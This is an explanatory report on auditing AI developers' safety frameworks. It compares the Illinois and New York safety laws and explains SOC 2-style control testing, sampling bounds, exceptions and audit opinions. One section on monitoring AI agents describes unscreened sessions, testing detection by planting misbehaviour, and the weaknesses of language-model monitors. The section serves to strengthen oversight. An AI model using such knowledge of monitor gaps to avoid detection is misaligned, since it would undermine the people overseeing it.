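Three American states have put intervals into law for the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026). The table below compares the two newer laws, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly, SB 315) and the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate). Most of their duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

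| Duty of a large developer | Illinois | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | From 1 January 2028 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Review the framework | Every year | Every year |
| Publish a material change to the framework, with reasons | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use of models | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
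| Report a critical safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Commission an independent audit | Every year from 2028 | No such duty |

The governor signed the final text of New York's law in March 2026, and its starting date is still 1 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), published on 27 November. The bill as introduced would have made large developers hire outside auditors, but an amendment removed the requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Infobae reports that a state-backed research centre at Binghamton University will help officials review the companies' frameworks, but that is different from testing whether a company followed its framework all year.

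New York's quarterly summaries are therefore closer to bridge letters than to audit reports, because the company writes them and nobody has to test them. State guidance now sets the quarterly deadlines, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Companies submit the summaries confidentially and the law exempts them from public records requests, so customers will not see them.

They carry more weight than an ordinary bridge letter. Both states forbid a large developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its own framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. New York's penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The wording looks broad enough to include a letter to customers, so a developer that sent a misleading bridge letter about its safety framework might have to answer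 to the attorney general as well as to its customers. That would discourage lying, but it would not help much with honest oversights, such as the account that nobody noticed was still open.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares Illinois with New York and California, the other two states with such laws, and notes that only Illinois requires audits. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer if that is later. Some press coverage, such as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, dates the Illinois law from the start of 2027 and mentions the audits in the same sentence, but the duty that starts on 1 January 2027 is to file a disclosure statement with the state.

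The Illinois law does not specify the period an audit must cover. A large developer must "annually retain" an independent third party to audit its compliance, and the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards. The report must contain, among other things, any material deviations, a detailed assessment of internal controls and the lead auditor's signature, but the law does not require start and end dates. An auditor would probably state them anyway, but the text does not clearly stop a company from asking for an audit of only three months of each year, or from leaving gaps between audits. Adding one sentence modeled on the certificate authorities' rule would close that loophole.

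The law also does not limit the lag, because it sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver the report. The company must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it. The duty to have a framework begins on 1 January 2028, so the first full-year audit period cannot end before 31 December 2028. If the auditor then took 96 days, as ANS's did in 2024, and the company used its full 30 days, the public would see the report on 6 May 2029, sixteen months after any breach in the first week of January 2028.

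## Testing whether controls worked throughout the period

Once management has settled the controls and the dates, the auditor has to find out whether each control worked every time it should have. She can test a control by inquiry, observation, inspection or reperformance.

### Four kinds of test

Inquiry means asking the people who run the control. For the leaver rule, the auditor might ask the head of IT how the department hears that someone has left. Observation means watching someone carry out the control, for example sitting beside a technician while he closes an account. Inspection means examining records or settings, such as the time stamp on each closed account and the leaving date in the personnel file. Reperformance means the auditor carries out the control herself. If the company compares its departed employees with its open accounts every week, she repeats one week's comparison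 from the same lists and sees whether she gets the same names.

Inquiry, which means asking staff how a control works, is the easiest test but gives the weakest evidence, because people may describe the rule while believing they are describing what happens. AUASB's *ASAE 3402*, the Australian version of the international standard for audits of service providers such as payroll processors, requires auditors to combine inquiry with other tests. Linford & Co also considers inquiry alone insufficient to test all the controls in a SOC 2 examination.

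The 2025 report on ANS Group shows why. ANS required its staff to acknowledge the employee handbook every year. The auditor, A-LIGN, asked the Head of Compliance about this and read the handbook, and noted no exceptions in either test. It then asked for the signed acknowledgements of 25 current employees, and none of them had acknowledged the handbook. The inquiry and the reading established only that ANS had the rule. If A-LIGN had stopped there, customers would have seen a clean result for a control that had failed for every employee in the sample.

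Observation has its own weakness, since people tend to follow the rules when an auditor is in the room. But some controls leave no record to inspect later, and AUASB notes that the auditor may have to test these at various times during the period. At an AI developer, one such control might be a meeting at which safety staff can object to a release. The minutes may record the decision but not the objections. An auditor who arrives in January to examine the previous year will have missed all the meetings, so she would have to arrange to attend some during the year under review.

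For the release sign-off itself, she would mostly rely on inspection, checking that the approval predates the release and that the approver had the authority to give it. She could also reperform part of the decision by applying the threshold in the developer's safety framework to the recorded evaluation scores and seeing whether she reaches the same result. Rerunning the evaluations would be a stronger test, but she would need specialists for that.

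### Whether the list is complete

Inspection usually starts from a list of events, which auditors call the population, and the company usually supplies it. If the list leaves out a release that skipped its sign-off, the auditor will not find that release however many items she tests.

Auditors therefore test the list too. In the *SOC 2 Type II Report* on minware, a small company that sells software for analysing engineers' productivity, the auditor, CBIZ CPAs, describes four checks. The auditor can inspect the source of the list, inspect the query or script that produced it, match its data against the source, and look for odd gaps in sequence or timing.

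Suppose an AI developer gives its auditor a list of eight releases. She would want to know whether it came from the system that deploys models or from a spreadsheet that the safety team keeps. The query that produced the list might leave out models that only selected customers received, or updates that kept an old model's name. To check for omissions, she would take each model identifier in the billing records and look for it on the list, just as she starts from the storage log when she tests access to a model's weights. She could also look for a missing number in the sequence of release tickets, or for an unusually long gap between releases.

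Auditors do not always do this well. *Thematic Review Audit sampling* (2023), by Britain's Financial Reporting Council, examined the methods of seven large audit firms and found that staff were often confused about the purpose of testing information that a client supplies. Two firms gave their staff little more than tables of sample sizes.

An internal model would be the hardest item to find. Researchers could use it for months without creating a release ticket or a bill, so the auditor would have to look for it in computing and storage records. If the developer does not keep those records, or can edit them, the auditor cannot confirm that the list is complete and should say so in her report.

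### What a clean sample shows

An auditor who cannot check every event usually checks a random sample. Suppose a control fails in a proportion p of a very large number of events. The chance that it worked in one randomly chosen event is 1 − p, so the chance that it worked in all n events of a random sample is (1 − p)ⁿ.

If she tests n events and finds no failures, she can ask how high p might still be. The usual method is to find the value of p at which a clean sample would turn up only 10% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.1 gives:

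p = 1 − 0.1^(1/n)

When a sample contains no deviations, the upper 90% confidence bound on the deviation rate is 8.8% for 25 items, 5.0% for 45 and 3.8% for 60. The AICPA's tables contain the same figures, and McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* reprints them with a stricter 95% version, in which the bound for 25 items is 11.3%.

The bound is roughly 2.3 divided by n, so the auditor has to double her sample to halve it. She would need 230 clean items to get it below 1% and 2,302 to get it below 0.1%. Very few auditors test that many items by hand.

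Each failure she finds raises the upper bound. In the leaver rule example, she tested 25 of 200 departures and found one account closed late. Her best estimate is that 4% of the accounts, or eight, were closed late, but the AICPA's table gives an upper bound of 14.7%, or about 29 accounts.

The formula holds only if the auditor chose the items at random. Linford & Co also accepts haphazard selection, where she picks items without a random-number tool, and block selection, where she takes a run of neighbouring items such as the five most recent. Neither method lets her calculate a bound. Block selection seems particularly unsuitable for a report on a whole year, because every item could come from the same week in December.

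Linford & Co also describes how it extends a sample when it finds failures. To check whether 389 employees attended security training, it starts with 25 of them. If one did not attend, it extends the sample to 40, and after a second failure to 60. If it finds a third, it concludes that the control did not work. The upper bounds on the failure rate for no failures in 25, one in 40 and two in 60 are 8.8%, 9.4% and 8.7%, so each stage in effect tests whether the failure rate is below about 10%.

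Extending the sample after a failure gives a bad control more chances to pass, though. A control with a failure rate of exactly 10% would pass a single test of 25 items about 7% of the time and the extended procedure about 12% of the time. The extended procedure therefore falls slightly short of the 90% confidence that Linford & Co aims for. The difference is small, but a reader who sees "two exceptions in a sample of 60" may want to know whether the auditor planned to test 60 items or extended a smaller sample.

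### Customary sample sizes

Most auditors take their sample sizes from a table, according to how often the control runs. The FRC review is the best published source for these sizes. It gives the AICPA's suggestions for weekly, monthly and quarterly controls, and the seven firms stay close to them. For controls that run several times a day, the firms' sizes range from 10 to 60. For yearly and daily controls, the table below relies on a weaker source, a practitioner's comment on Audit Assistant's help page *What is an appropriate way to select a sample for compliance testing?* The last column shows the chance of missing a control's only failure in the year, which equals the share of events the auditor did not test.

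| How often the control runs | Times a year | Items auditors usually test | Chance of missing a single failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Quarterly | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Monthly | 12 | 2 to 4 | 67% to 83% |
| Weekly | 52 | 5 to 9 | 83% to 90% |
| Daily | 250 | 20 to 40 | 84% to 92% |
| Several times a day | 1,000, for example | 10 to 60 | 94% to 99% |

The statistical basis for these numbers is somewhat weak. Six of the seven firms base their sample sizes at least partly on the AICPA's sampling guide, but the seventh uses no statistical model. Some firms at first struggled to explain to the FRC how their methods followed from the statistics. For small populations, AUASB suggests that auditors might test every instance of a quarterly control and select particular instances of a monthly or weekly one. It warns that results from hand-picked items are not evidence about the rest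 of the population.

The sample sizes in the FRC review also come from audits of financial statements, where tests of controls are only part of the evidence. An auditor who has tested 25 payment approvals will usually check some of the payments as well. A SOC 2 examination has no account balances to check, so its conclusions depend more on the tests of controls.

AUASB does not allow an auditor to test a smaller sample this year because last year's results were good, though it allows her to test more because of failures she found before. Under such a rule, an auditor who issues rolling quarterly reports and carries over results from earlier quarters would have to show that those results concern the period she is now reporting on, and that she is not using them in place of new tests.

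### Failures that are rare and grave

Suppose staff at an AI developer requested access to a model's weights 250 times in a year, and one of those requests was granted without the required approval. A random sample of 25 requests would miss it 90% of the time. A sample of 60 would miss it 76% of the time, and the auditor would have to test 225 requests to have a 90% chance of finding it.

Wolters Kluwer's *Sampling theory* criticizes auditors for treating a clean sample as a sign that a control worked every time. The company has an interest in saying this because it sells software that tests whole populations, but the arithmetic supports the criticism. A clean sample of 25 from 250 events is compatible with about 20 failures.

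Occasional failures are tolerable for many controls. If a few employees sign the handbook late, little harm follows, and customers mainly want to know whether the company usually gets it done. But a low average failure rate is not enough for controls that protect the weights of a dangerous model, because a thief needs to succeed only once. Auditors should therefore choose their testing method partly by how much harm a single failure could do, whereas the customary sample-size tables depend mostly on how often the control runs.

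She could improve her chances by looking where a bypass is most likely, for example at emergency access, weekend requests and approvals people gave to members of their own team. She could not infer the failure rate for the rest from these items, so she would still need a random sample to estimate it. With only 250 requests, each logged electronically, it would probably be easier to check them all.

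### A release gate and a monitoring system

An AI developer's controls operate at very different rates. A release gate, which stops any model from shipping until the safety team has signed off, might operate eight times a year, so the auditor can test all eight instances and avoid sampling error. If the list of releases is complete, the records are reliable, and all eight approvals are in order, she can conclude that the gate worked every time.

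She can say much less about the gate's reliability in general. If she treats the eight releases as a sample of how the company behaves, her 90% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 25%. Her result is a finding about those eight models and only modest evidence about the ninth.

Monitoring of AI agents is at the other extreme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's agents ran 500,000 sessions inside the company in a year and that the monitoring software failed to screen 500 of them. A random sample of 60 sessions would have a 94% chance of including none of the 500. But the auditor can write a short program that compares the session log with the monitoring log and lists all 500 unscreened sessions. She could then see whether they were spread over the year or all came from one team or one weekend. Some companies run tests like this continuously.

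Testing every session still leaves her with several things to check:

- **Sessions missing from the log.** The program cannot find a session that nobody logged. The auditor should compare the session log with a separate source, such as the records of computing use, just as she compared the list of releases with the billing records.
- **Follow-up of alerts.** A program can check whether somebody closed each alert within the deadline, but a person has to read the case to judge whether the investigation was any good. She could read all the serious alerts and a random sample of the others.
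- **Detection.** A session can pass through the monitor without the monitor noticing what went wrong in it. To test this she can plant examples of misbehaviour. If the monitor catches 100 out of 100, the upper bound on its miss rate is 2.3%, but only for misbehaviour like the examples she planted.

Auditors often use a shortcut for automated controls. Because a program does the same thing each time, AUASB accepts that testing how it is set up may be enough, provided the company also controls changes to it. This works for a system that refuses access to anyone without a recorded approval. It works much less well for a monitor that is itself a language model, because the model may react differently to two versions of the same misbehaviour and the developer may replace it several times a year. An auditor should repeat the planted tests after each replacement.

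### Controls that never operated

Some controls operate only in response to an event that may not happen during the period. If it doesn't happen, the auditor can still judge whether the control was suitably designed, but she has no evidence about whether it works.

The minware report, which covers the year to 30 September 2025, contains several of these. For three controls, CBIZ CPAs entered "Control did not operate" where the test result would normally be. Two of the controls covered who had to approve changes to minware's internal controls and how the company would tell outsiders about them. The auditor inspected the company's list of changes and found none. The third covered changes to confidentiality agreements, and there the auditor relied on the chief executive's word that nothing had changed. That evidence has the usual weakness of inquiry, and readers are unlikely to look for it in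 an entry like this.

Readers could also miss the entries themselves. The auditor's letter has a paragraph about controls that did not operate, but the only criterion it names is one about disposing of equipment that holds data. It doesn't mention the other three controls, probably because each belonged to a criterion for which other controls had operated. The opinion below that paragraph is unqualified and states that the controls "operated effectively throughout the period". A customer has to read the detailed results to learn that at least three of them had not operated at all.

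This matters more for AI developers, because safety frameworks consist largely of promises about what the company will do if something happens. Suppose a developer promises to add certain protections before it releases any model that crosses a threshold for help with biological weapons, and no model crosses it all year. The auditor should report that the control did not operate next to her opinion, not only in a table at the back.

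She should also test the claim that nothing triggered it. For each model on her list, including the internal ones, she would check that the developer ran the evaluations, recorded the results and compared them with the threshold. Otherwise, she could not tell whether there was no record of a crossing because no model crossed the threshold or because the developer forgot to test one. There is less she can test where the trigger is a judgement, as with Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

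A rehearsal would provide some evidence. The developer could give its staff an invented score above the threshold and have them go through the steps, while the auditor checks whether they know whom to call and whether the protections can be switched on in time. This would be a fairly mild test, because nobody in a rehearsal has to delay a profitable launch. The auditor should report it as a rehearsal and not count it as an instance of the control operating.

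### Controls that changed during the year

Companies also replace controls partway through a period. The auditor then tests each version for the days it was in force, as with a safety framework that changes mid-year. Accountants call the old version a superseded control, and AICPA (2017) covers the subject under its own heading in its guide to SOC 1, the related examination for services that affect customers' financial statements. Under AUASB's standard, the company's description of its system must include relevant details of changes during the period, and the auditor may ask specific questions about them.

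Suppose that until 31 August a developer approved access to its weights by email, and that from 1 September a system blocked anyone without an approval on file. There were 160 requests under the old control and 90 under the new one. If the auditor drew 25 requests from the whole year, she would get about 16 from the first group and 9 from the second. Even if she found no failures, her upper bound on the failure rate would be about 13% for the old control and 23% for the new one. To reach the usual 8.8% for each, she would need 25 requests from each group, or 50 in all. She might need fewer for the new control because it is automated, if she tests how the system is set up and who can change it.

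The records of the old control may be lost with the old software. AUASB requires an auditor to treat a selected item as a deviation if she cannot carry out her test, or a suitable alternative, on it. Twenty selected approvals whose emails were missing would then count as twenty deviations, even if every approval had been given. A developer that plans to replace a control should therefore tell its auditor beforehand, so that she can test the old one while it still exists or make sure that somebody keeps the records.

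Any failures she finds under the email system still belong in her report, even though the company has since replaced it.

When a company has made many changes at once, the AUASB allows a report to cover less than the usual six months if it is not practicable to wait or to cover both the old and new controls. An AI developer could make that argument in almost any year. Accepting it every time would leave the old controls untested, so whoever commissions the audit should require a second report on the months before the change.

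## Recording exceptions and reaching an opinion

When a test shows that a control did not work, the auditor records an exception, works out how serious it is, and decides whether it changes her conclusion about the period. Many auditors use "exception" and "deviation" interchangeably. In the leaver example, she tested 25 of 200 departures and found one account that stayed open for nine days, although the company's rule allows one day.

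### From a late account to an opinion

A SOC 2 Type II report contains a long table of controls, tests and results. Most results read "No exceptions noted". For the leaver rule, the auditor might write: "For 1 of 25 departures sampled, IT closed the account nine days after the employee left. The policy allows one day." Customers need both the number of failures and the sample size to work out that up to 14.7% of accounts might have closed late.

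She then asks why it happened. If the technician was ill and nobody covered for him, the rule was sound but the staff carried it out badly. If the person who left was a contractor and the personnel system alerts IT only about employees, the design is flawed. Every contractor who left during the year might still have an account, so she would need to test the contractors separately. CPA Exams Mastery's *Evaluating Deviations, Exceptions, and Forming the Opinion*, a study guide for accountancy candidates, treats a design flaw as usually more serious than a lapse.

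The *2009 Auditing Handbook A005 Glossary* (2009) defines an "anomaly" as a deviation that is "demonstrably not representative" of the rest. This is stricter than the "one-off" label that companies often give their failures. A failure caused by a technician's illness would not qualify, since technicians fall ill every year.

The auditor also looks for a compensating control, which is another control that limits the damage when the first one fails. The company's weekly comparison of departed employees with open accounts doesn't qualify here, because it should have caught this account by the seventh day and the account stayed open for nine. She records that failure as a second exception. A setting that accepts logins only from company laptops could compensate, provided that the employee returned his laptop on his last day, but she would have to test it like any other control. If the logs show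 that nobody used the account during the nine days, she knows that this failure did no harm, but a similar failure could still do harm in the future.

She then compares her findings with the criterion, which here requires the company to remove access that people should no longer have. Safari Books Online's *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements* summarises the American standard, under which her opinion states whether the subject meets the criteria "in all material respects". A failure is material if it could reasonably affect the decisions of people relying on the report. There is no formula for materiality, and two careful auditors may disagree. CPA Exams Mastery gives the example of a payroll provider where 4 of 25 departed contractors kept their access for 72 hours. Security software had detected and disabled suspicious activity within 24 hours, so the auditor rates the exception as moderate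 and gives an unqualified opinion. By the usual calculation, though, as many as 29% of departing contractors might have kept their access, and another auditor could reasonably have qualified the opinion.

The guide also suggests that an exception may be left out of the final report if the company fixes the control and it passes a new test before the period ends. That would be a mistake in a period-of-time report, because the control still failed for part of the period. The auditor should report the failure and the fix, with a date for each.

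Management can respond in writing to each exception. The auditor prints the responses at the back of the report but does not examine them or give an opinion on them.

### The four opinions

The choice of opinion depends on how serious and widespread the problem is, and on whether the auditor found a failure or could not get the evidence.

| What happened | Not material | Material, but confined to part of the subject | Material and pervasive |
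|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor found that controls failed | Unqualified | Qualified | Adverse |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Unqualified | Qualified | Disclaimer |

The PCAOB, which regulates audits of public companies' accounts in the US, sets out the same pattern in *AS 3105*. Varsity Tutors' *Attestation Reporting*, another study guide, applies the distinction between confined and pervasive problems to examinations like SOC 2.

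In the leaver example, the auditor would probably still give an unqualified opinion if one of the 25 accounts had closed late. If 12 had closed late and everything else had worked, she would probably give a qualified opinion naming the access criterion. If the company had also let staff change its software without approval and ignored its security alerts all year, an adverse opinion would be more likely. If the company had lost its personnel records, so that nobody could tell who had left, the auditor might have to disclaim an opinion, at least if she needed the same records to test many other controls.

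The Cloud Security Alliance points out that a company cannot, strictly speaking, "fail" a SOC 2 examination, because there is no pass mark. The American standards behind these opinions are under revision, so some of the wording may change. The accounting firm RSM has commented on a draft of 26 February 2026 that includes a new version of the section on examinations.

A report with exceptions can still carry an unqualified opinion because the opinion is about whether the company met the criteria, and a company usually has several controls for each criterion. If one control fails, the others may be enough. The audit firm Schellman says auditors could in theory find "a myriad of exceptions" and still give an unqualified opinion. Auditors have to explain a qualified opinion but not an unqualified one, even when there are many exceptions, so an unqualified opinion with ten exceptions is harder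 to assess than a qualified one with two.

### How often reports carry exceptions

Two accounting firms have published counts. KPMG's *SOC Reporting Benchmarking* (2024) covers more than 400 reports that its British firm issued between 2021 and 2023, including SOC 1, SOC 2 and some British equivalents. CBIZ's *2024 SOC Benchmark Report*, published in April 2025, covers 193 reports (120 SOC 1 and 73 SOC 2) from many kinds of service providers.

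| | KPMG | CBIZ |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with at least one exception | 98% of Type II reports, 59% of Type I | 54.9% of all reports |
| Reports with a qualified opinion | About 20% of all reports | 10.9% of all reports |

The gap in the first row is surprisingly wide. More controls mean more chances of an exception, but a difference in the number of controls can explain only part of the gap. By KPMG's figures, its reports had at most about 140 controls on average, against about 90 for CBIZ. If controls had failed equally often in both groups, a rough calculation suggests that at least a quarter of KPMG's Type II reports would have had no exceptions, instead of 2%. KPMG's auditors may test more strictly, or its clients may run their controls less well. CBIZ does not explain how it chose its reports, and if it relied on companies to hand them over, those with exceptions may have been slower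 to do so. Neither firm drew a random sample of all reports, and both sell the service they are describing.

The two sets of figures agree more closely on how often exceptions lead to a qualified opinion. In CBIZ's data, about 106 reports had exceptions and 21 had qualified opinions. If every qualified report had at least one exception, about four in five reports with exceptions still received an unqualified opinion. KPMG's percentages imply a similar share. CBIZ found a few reports that received unqualified opinions despite having eight to ten exceptions, mostly on the same subject, and it advises readers to ask why.

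According to KPMG, a company's first Type II report typically has many exceptions and may be qualified, and later reports have fewer exceptions. An AI developer's reports on its safety framework would probably follow the same pattern, so a first report with no exceptions would be a reason to look harder at how the auditor tested. Manual controls accounted for 89% of the exceptions KPMG found in tests of operating effectiveness, and many of an AI developer's most important controls, such as release approvals and reviews of evaluation results, are manual.

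### The handbook at ANS and the unfixed weaknesses at QuesTek

ANS Group's report for the year to 31 July 2024 lists one exception in its section for management's responses. The employee handbook and code of conduct, which staff are meant to acknowledge every year, "were not acknowledged for 25 of 25 current employees sampled". From that sample, the auditor could be 90% confident that at least 91% of staff had not acknowledged them. ANS had probably never put the annual step into practice.

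ANS listed this control under three criteria, which concern integrity, accountability and internal communication. Management's assertion that the controls had operated effectively did not mention the exception, and the auditor issued an unqualified opinion without giving a reason. She may have decided that ANS's other controls were enough, since the company also described background checks on new staff and a handbook form that they sign on their first day. Other auditors have been stricter about handbooks. Of the reasons for qualified opinions that CBIZ counted, 7.1% concerned staff who had not reviewed the code of conduct or handbook, although those failures occurred at hiring.

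QuesTek Innovations' *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* ended differently. QuesTek sells software for designing materials, and its report covers the three months from 27 November 2023 to 26 February 2024. The company promised to scan its systems for weaknesses every month, hire people to try to break in at least once a year, and fix serious weaknesses within the deadlines in its service level agreements (SLAs). The auditor, Insight Assurance, found that QuesTek had done the scans and the break-in test. But all 24 high-risk weaknesses sampled from the scans and all three from the break-in test were "not remediated in accordance with company SLA's".

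Insight Assurance qualified its opinion and named four criteria that the failures affected. QuesTek's management repeated the exception in its own assertion, so anyone who read only the first few pages would know about it. However, the opinion gives the wording of one criterion twice, under two different numbers. The detailed results also list the same failures under a fifth criterion, on managing changes to systems, which the opinion does not name. A customer cannot tell whether the auditor thought QuesTek met that criterion or simply left it out.

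Both companies failed every item in the samples concerned, so the different opinions probably reflect the likely consequences of the failures. An employee who has not signed a handbook this year may well behave just as he would have if he had signed it, while an attacker can use an unfixed weakness the day he finds it. Looking for weaknesses also achieves little if they are not fixed, and it would have been hard to find another control that made up for that.

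KPMG recommends that a response to an exception cover how far the problem extends, which other controls worked, whether any harm resulted, and who will fix it, and by when. The table applies that list to the three responses.

| | ANS, handbook | QuesTek, scans | QuesTek, break-in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far the problem extends | Not covered | Most findings concerned encryption settings; nothing on other periods | Not covered |
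| Other controls that worked | Staff sign when they join | Monthly updates fixed weaknesses in the operating system | Fixes go live before staff close the ticket |
| Whether harm resulted | Not covered | What an attacker could do, but not whether anyone did | Not covered |
| Who will fix it, and when | "Looking to" add it to annual staff reviews; no date | Management will review scan results; no date | Suggests a clause for fixes that take longer than three days |

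QuesTek's response on the scans is the most useful of the three because QuesTek admits the cause. A contractor had reported the weaknesses and discussed them in monthly reviews, but QuesTek never asked it to fix them. The response on the break-in test reads more like an objection. Management argues that staff often leave a ticket open for some time after fixing the weakness. If that happened here, the auditor may have measured when tickets were closed instead of when weaknesses were fixed. She could have settled this by checking when the fixes went live, but she did not examine the response, so readers cannot know who was right. Management's proposal to allow more time for fixes in its agreements might be sensible, but some delays that now count as exceptions would then count as compliant.

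ANS responded with a plan that had no owner or deadline. KPMG found across its own reports that companies often did not fix their exceptions, which came back in later years.

### What the report leaves out

Readers can dispute an exception that an audit report records, but they will find it harder to notice what the auditor never examined or tested only lightly.

The 2024 ANS report covers the managed services that ANS runs from Manchester, although the company operates from five sites. A customer of another ANS service would learn little from it.

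**Suppliers.** ANS relies on Microsoft's cloud and QuesTek on Amazon's. Both auditors excluded the supplier ("carved it out") and stated that they had not evaluated its controls. This is normal. In CBIZ's sample, 89.6% of reports involved such suppliers, 2.8 of them on average, and 96% of those reports carved them all out. The companies' own controls work as intended only if the suppliers' controls do too, so a customer would need the suppliers' reports as well. If an AI developer keeps its model weights on rented computers, an auditor could give a clean opinion on access to the weights without having examined the building or staff of the company that owns the computers.

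Under the international standard, an auditor has to give the sample size only where she found a deviation. ANS's auditor tested approvals on "a sample of system changes", which could mean two changes or sixty. For the analysis of critical security incidents, she looked at one example. Elsewhere she concluded from policies and guides that ANS had restored its systems after incidents, with no exceptions noted. Such documents can show what staff should do after an incident, but not whether they did it. A reader should therefore compare the wording of each test with the wording of the control.

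An auditor may rely partly on tests that the company's internal auditors carried out. According to CBIZ, the AICPA's guide stopped requiring auditors to disclose this reliance in October 2022.

An auditor can mistake a control's failure for a period in which the control was never needed. Suppose a developer promises to investigate every staff report of a possible breach of its safety framework. An employee reports one to his manager in a chat message, and the manager never enters it in the case register. The auditor finds the register empty and, in good faith, writes "No occurrences during the period", although the control failed the one time it was needed. To reduce this risk, she could search for reports outside the register, for example by interviewing staff, and describe in the results how she confirmed that there were none. Readers now have less warning of "no occurrences" entries. CBIZ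 notes that auditors no longer have to add a paragraph to their letter when most controls under a criterion had no occasion to operate.

### A release that shipped before the signature

No auditor seems to have published a SOC 2-style exception for an AI developer's safety framework, so the example below is invented. It concerns the release gate in a year with eight releases.

| Part of the entry | Text |
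|---|---|
| Control | The head of safety signs a model's evaluation report before any customer can use the model. |
| Test | For all eight releases in the period, compared the time of the signature with the time of the first customer request. Checked the list of releases against billing records. |
| Result | Exception noted. For 1 of 8 releases, customers used the model for 62 hours before the head of safety signed. The evaluations had finished before the release, and all scores were below the threshold. |
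| Cause | The product team thought that she had signed. The deployment system does not check for a signature. |
| Management's response (not examined) | From 1 September the deployment system will block any model without a signature. The head of engineering is responsible. |

One auditor might leave the opinion unqualified. She takes the criterion to be that the developer tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release and holds back any that cross the threshold. The dated evaluation logs prove that the developer did this for all eight releases. In the one exception, the head of safety signed the report after the release, but the report had not changed since release day. Because the auditor tested every release, she does not have to worry that a sample missed other exceptions. She lists the exception in the results and, to help readers, might also mention it near the opinion.

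Another might qualify it, because she reads the framework as promising that someone with the authority to stop a release will review the evidence first, and for 62 hours after launch nobody had. The signature matters because the scores may be wrong, for instance if the testers gave the model poor instructions. Refusing to sign is also harder after launch, since it would mean withdrawing a product that customers are using. The cause makes the exception more serious, because the deployment system did not block unsigned releases and the other seven signatures came on time only because people remembered. If she treats the eight releases as a sample of how the company behaves, the upper 90% bound on the failure rate is 41%. Monitoring after the release might limit misuse, but it is a poor substitute for a check that was supposed to come first.

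The second grading seems better if the sign-off is a commitment in the safety framework, because the auditor is judging the company against that commitment and no other control fulfils it. The first is defensible if the framework only requires evaluations before release and the company added the sign-off as an extra precaution. If a deputy with the same authority had reviewed and signed the report before the launch, the auditor could count that as a compensating control and leave the opinion unqualified in either case.

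This argument is better settled before the auditor finds an exception, because by then the company paying her has a strong interest in the answer. Before the period starts, she and whoever commissions the audit could agree on a short list of controls, such as release approval and access to model weights, for which a single failure without a compensating control leads to a qualified opinion.

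## What readers do with an exception

An exception in a SOC 2 report has no automatic consequence. The auditor cannot order the company to fix anything, and the company may keep selling its service even if the auditor's opinion is qualified. Customers and their own auditors have to work out whether the failure affects them and what to do about it.

### From the report to a decision

The steps below largely follow Deloitte's *Reviewing third-party SOC reports* (2025), a guide for companies that depend on outside suppliers.

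1. Check that the report covers the service the customer buys and the months in which the customer relied on it.
2. Read the opinion and, if the auditor qualified it, note which criteria she named.
3. List every exception in the detailed results, even if the opinion is unqualified.
4. Match each exception to the customer's own data and operations.
5. Check that the customer is doing what the report assumes it does.
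6. Ask the supplier for proof that it has fixed the problem.
7. Accept the risk, compensate for it or leave the supplier, and write down the reason.

Many readers would be tempted to stop after the second step. HITRUST's *The Assurance Gap* examined 103 SOC 2 reports from 37 audit firms. All 103 had unqualified opinions, but 40% contained at least one exception, and those reports averaged 3.6. HITRUST sells a rival certification, and its sample was probably not typical, since about 11 of the 103 opinions would have been qualified at the rate CBIZ found. But CBIZ's reports showed the same pattern.

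In the fourth step, failures in access controls deserve attention first. Access controls account for 17% of the exceptions in KPMG's reports but only 8% of the controls. An exception also matters more if it concerns a system that holds the customer's data, and Forvis Mazars' *SOC Reports as a Defensible Risk Management Tool* (2026) advises readers to rank exceptions this way.

The fifth step concerns complementary user entity controls, usually shortened to user controls, which are things the customer has to do for the supplier's own controls to work. In the leaver example, a payroll supplier can close the account of a customer's former employee only if the customer tells it that the person has left. The supplier lists these duties in its report, but its auditor does not test whether customers carry them out. In an example from Linford & Co, a departed employee could still get into the supplier's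 system for up to 59 days even with a user control in place. Wolf & Company's *Understanding Complementary User Entity Controls* advises customers to decide whether each duty applies, find the control that meets it, record the answer and fix any gap.

For the sixth step, a reader should look for evidence dated after the fix, since a new policy shows only that the supplier intends to do better. The report may help a little. Under PCAOB's *AI 18* ("AI" stands for "auditing interpretation"), an auditor who has found the causes of an exception, or learned how far the fix has progressed, should include this in the description of the tests. If the report doesn't cover the fix, the customer can ask the supplier to have its auditor do extra tests, or send its own auditor if the contract allows it. Deloitte warns that customers without such a clause may be unable to check for themselves.

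### One exception worked through to a decision

Suppose a manufacturer keeps unreleased alloy recipes in a supplier's design software. The supplier's report has the same exception as QuesTek's report, where none of the 24 serious weaknesses sampled had been fixed on time. The rest of this example is invented.

The report covers the six months to 30 June, and the manufacturer's reviewer reads it on 1 October, so the newest evidence is 93 days old. The report covers the software she uses but not the cloud company that hosts the software, so she requests that company's report too. The opinion is qualified, and she finds one more exception in the results, about two new employees who took their security training late. She writes that the late training does not affect the recipes and moves on.

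The weaknesses do affect the recipes, because they were on the servers where the recipes are stored. She checks the user controls and finds that the manufacturer was supposed to tell the supplier when its own employees left. Three former employees still have working accounts, and she has these closed that afternoon.

She then asks for a new scan and for any sign that an attacker used the weaknesses. The supplier sends a scan from mid-September that shows 21 of the 24 fixed. The supplier keeps access logs for only 90 days, so nobody can tell whether an attacker got in before July.

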